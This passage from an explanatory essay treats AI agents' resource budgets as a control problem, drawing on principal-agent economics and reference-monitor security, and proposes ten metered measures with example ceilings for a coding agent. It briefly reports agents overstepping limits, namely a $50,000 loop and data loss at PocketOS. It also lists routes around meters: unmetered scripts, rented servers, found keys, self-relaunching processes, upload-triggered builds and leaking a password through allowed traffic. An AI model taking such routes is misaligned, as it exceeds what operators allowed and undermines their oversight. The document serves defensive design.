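The cases differ in whether anyone meant to get around the limit. Nobody intended the accounting agent's $50,000 loop, whereas the 2016 Ethereum attacker searched for underpriced instructions. A ceiling based on average use may be good enough for accidents, but an attacker will trigger the worst case repeatedly. An AI agent can behave much like the attacker without any bad intent, because it looks for an efficient way to do its task. If it can see its budget, an unmetered route will appear to use none of it.

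The cases also differ in what the limit was for. Billing mistakes can often be reversed, as when AWS reduced the DN42 operator's bill. But an Ethereum node that takes too long to check a block has already fallen behind, and a refund wouldn't have restored PocketOS's data. A meter used only for billing can therefore report late, but a limit meant to prevent harm has to act before the resource is used.

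The last difference is how much of the system the operator can see. A single machine is a closed system, so an operator can find unmetered use by comparing the machine's total with the sum of the meters. Ethereum is also closed, because a program there can act only through instructions on a price list, so its failures came from wrong prices. The internet is open, and nobody can add up everything an agent does there. In the open cases, the usual failure was a route that the operator or provider had not thought to limit, such as a free account, a rented server or a key in a forgotten file.

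### Why use moves to what the budget doesn't count

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers based on test scores. Teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure.

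In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer pays a rate α for each unit of measured work. If measurement is exact, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the worker's cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the worker's cost of doing still more of it. Suppose B₁ is $10 and B₂ is $8. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is the full $10. If they compete for the worker's time and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate falls to $6. If doing one makes the other easier and C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5, the best rate rises to $14.

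In the extreme case, the worker has no preference between the tasks and the unmeasured one is essential. The best rate is then zero, because any reward for the measured task would draw all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage.

Rewarding measured work draws effort toward what is measured, whereas a budget discourages the use of measured resources and so pushes the agent toward whatever the budget doesn't count. A looser token ceiling would reduce that pressure, as a fixed wage reduces the pressure on teachers to favor measured work, but it would also let the agent do more with tokens.

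Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, restricting what the worker may do, suits agents better. They assume that it is easier for an employer to ban an activity than to monitor how much of it goes on. A ban on personal phone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule that calls may take up 2% of working hours. The harder the main job is to measure and reward, the more of these other activities the employer should ban. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a sensible response to poor measurement.

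An employer may be right to ban even a valuable private activity if the worker would spend too much time on it. Suppose an hour of the main job is worth $10 to the employer. The employer should allow a private activity that would take five hours and be worth $70 to the worker, because the main job would produce only $50 in that time. Another activity might be worth $75 in its first five hours, but the worker would continue for 20 hours and gain only $150 in total. The employer should ban this one, because the main job would produce $200 in those 20 hours.

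This is a reason not to meter every service an agent might misuse. The DN42 operator could have set limits on servers, load balancers and functions, but a key without permission to rent anything would have been simpler and safer.

An operator can also divide the work between two agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest. Similarly, one agent could write and test code on a machine without a network connection, where the operator can meter nearly everything. A second agent, with very few permissions, could fetch the software the first one needs.

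The comparison is limited because the employer in the model knows every activity the worker might take up. An operator cannot list everything that an agent able to write its own programs might do, so a list of banned activities will always be incomplete.

### Complete mediation

Computer security deals with this by forbidding everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions, and checking every action against the list. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed such a check for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. The report called it a reference monitor. It would examine every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and it had to meet three requirements:

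- nobody can tamper with it;
- it always runs;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An agent's meter needs the same properties. A time limit in a file that the agent can edit is not tamperproof. The Linux kernel is far too large to verify fully, which is one reason researchers keep finding kernel resources that it does not meter.

Anderson's example of a check that doesn't always run closely resembles the control-group cases. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when the program needed to read or write a device, the operating system did so on its behalf, with that check suspended. Linux containers later escaped their processor limits through work the kernel did for them.

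Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the rule of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. Meters have missed start-up time, which AWS often didn't bill for, and work that Linux did while cleaning up after a container, which TORPEDO found. Saltzer and Schroeder also required a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which in a budget is the problem of attribution.

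They also recommended denying access by default, because designers of a large system will overlook some objects. Users soon complain if a list of permitted actions omits a useful one, but perhaps nobody notices if a list of forbidden actions omits a dangerous one. In an agent's budget, any resource without a stated ceiling should therefore have a ceiling of zero. Ordinary limits in Linux control groups instead start at "max", although Heo notes that exclusive allocations of a resource start at zero.

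Counting usage is harder than checking permission because the meter has to keep a record of what the agent has already used. Zhu and Wang point out that two sub-agents can hold copies of the same permission without widening what the group may do, but both may spend the same last dollar.

### Ten measures for an agent's budget

The nine cases suggest these ten measures, each for something that the other ceilings would limit too loosely.

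| Measure | Unit | Where the meter sits | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens, including hidden reasoning | Tokens over the whole task | Gateway to the model provider, checked against the bill | Long loops, and reasoning beyond the output limit |
| Processor and accelerator time | Core-seconds and GPU-seconds | The host, outside the agent's container | Scripts that do the work without tokens |
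| Memory and storage | Bytes, plus numbers of files and open files | The host's kernel and filesystem | Tiny objects that fill a shared table |
| Processes and sub-agents | Number at once and total started | The kernel for processes, the launching software for sub-agents | Scripts that relaunch themselves, and a new allowance for each helper |
| Network traffic | Bytes each way, and a list of destinations | A proxy or firewall outside the container | Work sent elsewhere, mining and bulk copying |
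| Outside calls | Calls to each service | A gateway that holds the keys | A service that does the work for the agent |
| Money | Dollars spent, reserved or promised | The same gateway, with a second cap at the provider | Costs that arrive late, and subscriptions that continue |
| Elapsed time and leftovers | Minutes, and a list of what is still running | The operator's clock and the provider's records | Slow loops, and servers that outlive the task |
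| Other people's resources | Accounts opened, keys used, requests to each host | The proxy and the gateway | Free allowances, stolen keys and overloaded neighbours |
| Irreversible actions | Number of each kind | The gateway or host that carries them out | Harm from a single short request |

Tokens and dollars are gone once the agent uses them, but memory and processes become free again when a program ends. A limit on what an agent holds at one moment therefore doesn't limit the total it uses over time. A script that ends each copy of itself before starting the next could run forever under a limit of two processes at once, so the budget also needs a limit on the total number of processes started or on time.

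Control groups cap only the rate of processor use, so the operator's software has to read the group's running count and stop the group when the count reaches the ceiling. The rate limit also doesn't apply to real-time processes, which Linux schedules ahead of ordinary ones, so the agent must not have permission to start any. Heo writes that the operator can guarantee some memory to a group that contains the monitoring software, so that the agent can't starve the software of memory. The operator can also kill every process in the agent's group at once, even if some are starting copies of themselves at the time.

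The best place to meter spending depends on what the operator needs to see. *Token Budgets* notes that an agent's own software can't bypass a cap on the provider's servers. But such a cap can't combine spending across providers or divide a session's allowance among the agents that share it. A gateway can do both, though it counts only what passes through it. An operator who uses several providers therefore needs a cap at each, plus a gateway for the combined total.

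Irreversible actions are hard to count because an agent can request the same one in several ways. It might delete a record with a tool, a command or a web browser, and a meter that covered only the tool would miss the other two. Zhu and Wang's design translates each request into a standard description before counting it, so all three count as the same deletion, but someone still has to write the translation for every route.

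An agent's use of other people's resources is the hardest to meter, because the operator can't see inside their machines. A request that takes the agent a moment to send may take a small server minutes to answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice applies most clearly here, so the operator should forbid the agent from opening new accounts or using keys it finds, and should limit how often it may contact any host.

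### Example ceilings for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a medium-sized software project, run the tests and propose the change to the project's maintainers. The ceilings below are illustrative. Some draw on measurements by Zheng and colleagues, but nobody has tested this budget.

| Measure | Illustrative ceiling |
|---|---|
| Model tokens | 2 million, including reasoning and sub-agents |
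| Processor and accelerator time | 600 core-seconds, on at most two cores; no GPU |
| Memory and storage | 6 GB of memory; 5 GB of new data in at most 200,000 files; 10,000 open files |
| Processes and sub-agents | 300 processes at once and 20,000 in total; two sub-agents in total |
| Network traffic | 1 GB in and 50 MB out, to the code host and one software library |
| Outside calls | 300 downloads and three code uploads |
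| Money | $10; no subscriptions or rentals |
| Elapsed time and leftovers | 45 minutes; nothing left running |
| Other people's resources | No new accounts or found keys; one request a second to each host |
| Irreversible actions | None; a person approves the change |

In Zheng and colleagues' measurements, tasks averaged 5.8 minutes at 13.2% of a core with one model and 10.8 minutes at 7.6% with the other. Both come to a little under 50 core-seconds per task, so a budget of 600 core-seconds leaves plenty of room for slower tests. If the operator's software reads the count once a second, an agent on two cores can exceed the budget by about two core-seconds.

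The memory ceiling allows for the highest peak in those tests, about 4 GB. Agents often ran the same tests repeatedly, and in the worst case 502 MB of memory from earlier attempts remained in use, so a later attempt may exceed a ceiling that was high enough for the first.

The money ceiling has to be high enough for the agent to reach the token ceiling. If tokens cost an average of $3 per million, all 2 million cost $6, which leaves $4 of the $10 budget for other services. With a model that costs $10 per million, the agent would run out of money after a million tokens, and the token ceiling would have no effect.

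Code uploads need their own ceiling because many code hosts automatically build and test each new version. If a build uses two cores for ten minutes, each upload causes 1,200 core-seconds of work on the host's machines, twice what the agent may use locally. With three uploads and its full local allowance, the agent can cause up to 4,200 core-seconds of work, seven times its local ceiling. An operator who treats an upload as only a small data transfer would miss this.

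Ceilings with this much room don't prevent all waste. One agent in the tests retried 56 times in a row. If each attempt took five seconds on one core, that would use 280 core-seconds, less than half the allowance. The operator could add a separate rule that stops the agent after, say, ten identical failures. To check the whole budget, the operator should imagine the agent reaching every ceiling without producing anything useful, and lower any ceiling that would make this unacceptable.

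### What the list can't guarantee

Nobody can prove that the list is complete. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", which the Air Force used to test security by trying to break in. A team could find a flaw, but its failure to find one left the state of the system unknown. Likewise, an operator who tries and fails to get around a budget still doesn't know whether it can be done. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that mechanisms that seem logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them.

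Metering every resource also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing what its budget allows. In the example, the agent may send 50 megabytes to the code host, which is more than enough to publish a password in a public comment. Zhu and Wang exclude hidden channels like this from their guarantee. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping passwords off the agent's machine.

The agent's code can also use resources after the task ends. Once a maintainer accepts the change, the code runs on the company's servers with the company's permissions, and the resources it uses don't count against the agent's budget. An inefficient change could cost far more than $10 a month, and a malicious one could open accounts or start programs that the agent's budget did not allow. The reviewer can prevent this only by noticing the problem in the code, so the code needs its own permissions and ceilings when it runs.
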